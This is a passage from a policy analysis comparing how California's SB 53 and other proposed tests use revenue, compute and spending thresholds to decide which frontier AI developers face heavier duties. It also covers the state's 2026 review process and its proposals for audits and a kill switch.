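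The next table shows which of these developers would fall under each test's main rules, which for SB 53 are the heavier duties. It includes the either-or test in Anthropic's June 2026 framework.

| Test | No sales | Carmaker | Open-weight | Consortium | Rich, small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: above 10^26, and group revenue above $500m | No | Yes | No | Depends on who controls it | No |
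| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on a university exemption | No |
| ARI: 10^26, and $100m on training in a year | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the value of free compute | No, unless the regulator moves the line |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1bn on AI research | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Either 10^26 or $100m of compute on one model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: above 10^25, and either AI revenue above $500m or AI research above $1bn | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
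| EU rules | Not before release | Probably not | Yes, if available in the EU | Probably, if available in the EU | Yes, if available in the EU |

SB 53 is the only test here that applies its main rules to the carmaker but not to the laboratory without sales, because car sales count towards its revenue threshold and investor-funded research does not. The laboratory and the open-weight developer still have SB 53's lighter duties.

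The spending tests work better for the laboratory without sales, but whether they cover it depends on the spending threshold. If it spent $900 million on research one year and planned to spend no more the next, it would fall outside both Ball and Ramakrishnan's test and Anthropic's. Many well-funded start-ups would too. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would last two and a half years at $1.2 billion a year.

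The tests' results differ more sharply for the open-weight developer. It spends far too little on research to meet a $1 billion threshold, but New York's original test and ARI's both cover it because they set the threshold at $100 million. In this case, the size of the threshold matters more than whether the law counts research or compute spending.

Unlike most companies, the consortium didn't pay for its compute. It trained its model on a public supercomputer that would have cost $209 million to rent. New York's original act priced compute at market rates, so the run would meet its cost threshold. The act exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research, but a consortium with its own legal identity might not qualify. The test in ARI's blueprint is based on what a developer has "spent", and a court could find that the consortium spent nothing.

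SB 53 has no academic exemption. The consortium's $30 million in grants is far below the $500 million revenue threshold, but if one university controls the consortium, that university's income counts too. A large university with a teaching hospital takes in well over that amount each year from tuition, patients and research contracts. A public university might avoid this by arguing that it isn't a "person" under the act. If ten universities share control equally, possibly none of them counts as an affiliate.

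California may have to answer this question for a project of its own. SB 53 provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that should be part of the University of California if possible, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If researchers trained a large enough model on the cluster, they would raise the question of how the act's definitions apply to them.

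Whether a test covers the rich laboratory depends mainly on whether it requires a model above 10^26 operations. The laboratory spends $600 million a year on training, six times ARI's figure, but a test with that requirement still excludes it. The either-or test in the fifth row also excludes it, because its largest run cost only $49 million on newer chips. At the H100 rate, the same run would cost $111 million and bring the laboratory under the test, although the model would be no more dangerous.

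The EU rules easily cover a wealthy laboratory because their compute threshold is one-tenth of California's. They are still weak on unreleased models, and they exempt models developed solely for scientific research.

### Administering a spending test

A spending test would still leave California with accounting disputes. Suppose a laboratory buys chips for $4.5 billion and expects them to last five years. If the law counts the full purchase when the laboratory pays, the laboratory immediately passes a $1 billion threshold. If the law spreads the cost over the chips' life, they count for $900 million a year, and the laboratory passes the threshold only if it spends more than $100 million on everything else.

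The same chips may be used both to train models and to serve customers, so their cost has to be divided between research and sales. A laboratory near the threshold would want to assign as much of it as possible to customers. Salaries raise a similar problem when researchers also work on products. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of the research is also uncertain, because it depends on whether a project aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition". A company could tell investors that a project is a step towards general intelligence and tell the state that the same project is office software.

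A test that counts only compute spending is simpler to apply, because cloud providers' invoices record it. But an investor that owns a cloud business could rent chips at half price to a developer it has invested in, or supply them in return for shares, which would lower the developer's recorded spending. Valuing compute at market prices, as New York's original act did, removes the benefit of a discount, but the developer must then estimate what its compute would have cost elsewhere. A company can also split its spending among subsidiaries, though courts could apply the doctrines they use against other evasion through corporate structure.

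An either-or test is more expensive to administer because a developer has to keep two sets of figures, but it is also harder to evade. Under Anthropic's version, a laboratory above the compute threshold would have to hold down both its AI revenue and its research budget to avoid coverage, and limiting research spending would slow its work.

The simplest fix to SB 53's upper tier would be an either-or test of this kind, which would keep the revenue threshold and add one for spending. A frontier developer would then count as large if its group had revenue above $500 million or if it spent, say, $250 million a year on AI research. This would add the laboratory without sales and the open-weight developer from the table. The carmaker would stay in, and the rich laboratory would stay out unless legislators also changed the compute threshold.

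### How California can change its definitions

Only a new statute can change SB 53's definitions, though legislators had considered faster methods. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models that could update by regulation which models the bill covered. The July 2025 version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over the definition of a large developer, to keep the bill up to date with technology, according to the California State Assembly. By September legislators had replaced that power with an annual report from the California Department of Technology (CDT).

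The change made the threshold slower to update. The Attorney General could have adopted a rule within a year without a vote in the Legislature, after public notice, at least 45 days for comments and a legal review. The argument for the change is that moving the threshold decides who faces civil penalties, and elected legislators should make that decision. They did let the Office of Emergency Services adopt one kind of regulation, which approves federal standards that developers may follow for incident reporting, so they didn't oppose all delegation.

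The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of the frontier burdens harmless models. The risks of a broad definition and a narrow one both grow if the text stays fixed while the technology changes.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced on Public.Law, requires CDT to report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. CDT must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

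The instruction to cover "well-resourced" companies in the upper tier is easily broad enough to allow a spending test. A start-up with $3 billion from investors is well resourced in any ordinary sense, and the instruction doesn't mention revenue. CDT must also aim for a definition of "frontier model" that fits models at the frontier of AI development. That gives it a reason to reconsider the compute threshold, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can now be at the frontier.

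CDT must take five factors into account when it forms its recommendations. Two are similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and governments. Under the other three, CDT should favour definitions that a developer can apply early, that are simple and that outsiders can verify. These three are close to the criteria that the July text gave the Attorney General.

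The practical factors favour different tests. A company can predict its own research budget, but outsiders can rarely check it. Designation does badly on early notice, because a developer doesn't know whether it is covered until the regulator decides. A developer can predict its training compute, but outsiders have almost no way to observe it. When the developer is private, no test in the table does well on all three factors unless the law also makes the developer disclose the figures.

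The instruction on federal law is stronger than the other factors. CDT "shall align" with a definition in a federal law or regulation so far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. This does not apply to a discussion draft. If Congress adopted a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, CDT would normally have to recommend the same threshold for California, assuming the federal law left SB 53 in force.

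The California Department of Technology (CDT) gets limited evidence about developers from its process. It told people who used its online comment form not to submit confidential or proprietary information. This is a sensible protection for companies, since CDT may publish the responses with the submitters' names, but it means a developer could not use the form to tell CDT in confidence how much compute its models took, the figure CDT most needs.

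The form closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure. CDT can still use the disclosure because it must assess recent developments as well as the comments it received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports, lists no filing for the first report and no end date for the series.

CDT is instructed to review only these three definitions, not "affiliate", "foundation model" or "critical safety incident". It could still raise the affiliate problem when it advises on large developers. Legislators don't have to follow its recommendations or wait for them.

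### The 2026 proposals

OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Its revenue is far above the threshold, so a change to the revenue test would not affect its duties, but it could make a large difference to smaller rivals.

On 18 September, Newsom responded to the year's hacks by AI agents with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told the Government Operations Agency to study several amendments to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. One would make all large frontier developers host independent verification organisations in their laboratories for regular audits. Others would require independent checks of companies' frameworks and reports, require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widen the definition of critical safety incidents.

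The order does not mention the revenue test, but the on-site audits would make the test more important. A developer whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would have to admit outside auditors as well as write a framework. The laboratory without sales would not be audited, however capable its unreleased models were.

Other duties in the order might need a different test for coverage. A shutdown mechanism depends on the model and the machines it runs on, and the order's shutdown provision refers to frontier models without mentioning the developer's size. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the state's earlier expert group for recognising that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. Within SB 53, too, legislators could reasonably use a developer's resources to decide who pays for auditors and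 a model's abilities to decide which models need a shutdown plan.

The state published its recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Johnson (2026) calls the recommendations sweeping in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

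The governor's summary of the recommendations gives no revenue or compute threshold. Read literally, "all AI companies" would include a two-person start-up that builds a recipe app, which seems unlikely to be the intent. If the phrase means developers already covered by SB 53, the gaps in that law's definitions would remain. A cap on self-improvement would need particular care over whom it covers, because a laboratory can have its models design their successors without selling anything. If the cap applied only to large frontier developers as SB 53 defines them, a laboratory funded by investors could continue as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million.

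In a November 2026 Carnegie report, Ziosi and her co-authors list which companies to cover among the early choices in carrying out the law that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. State agencies can influence that choice through the California Department of Technology's advice and through how they interpret unclear terms, but they cannot change the $500 million revenue threshold.

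Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes over, which is also when CDT's first report is due. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house.
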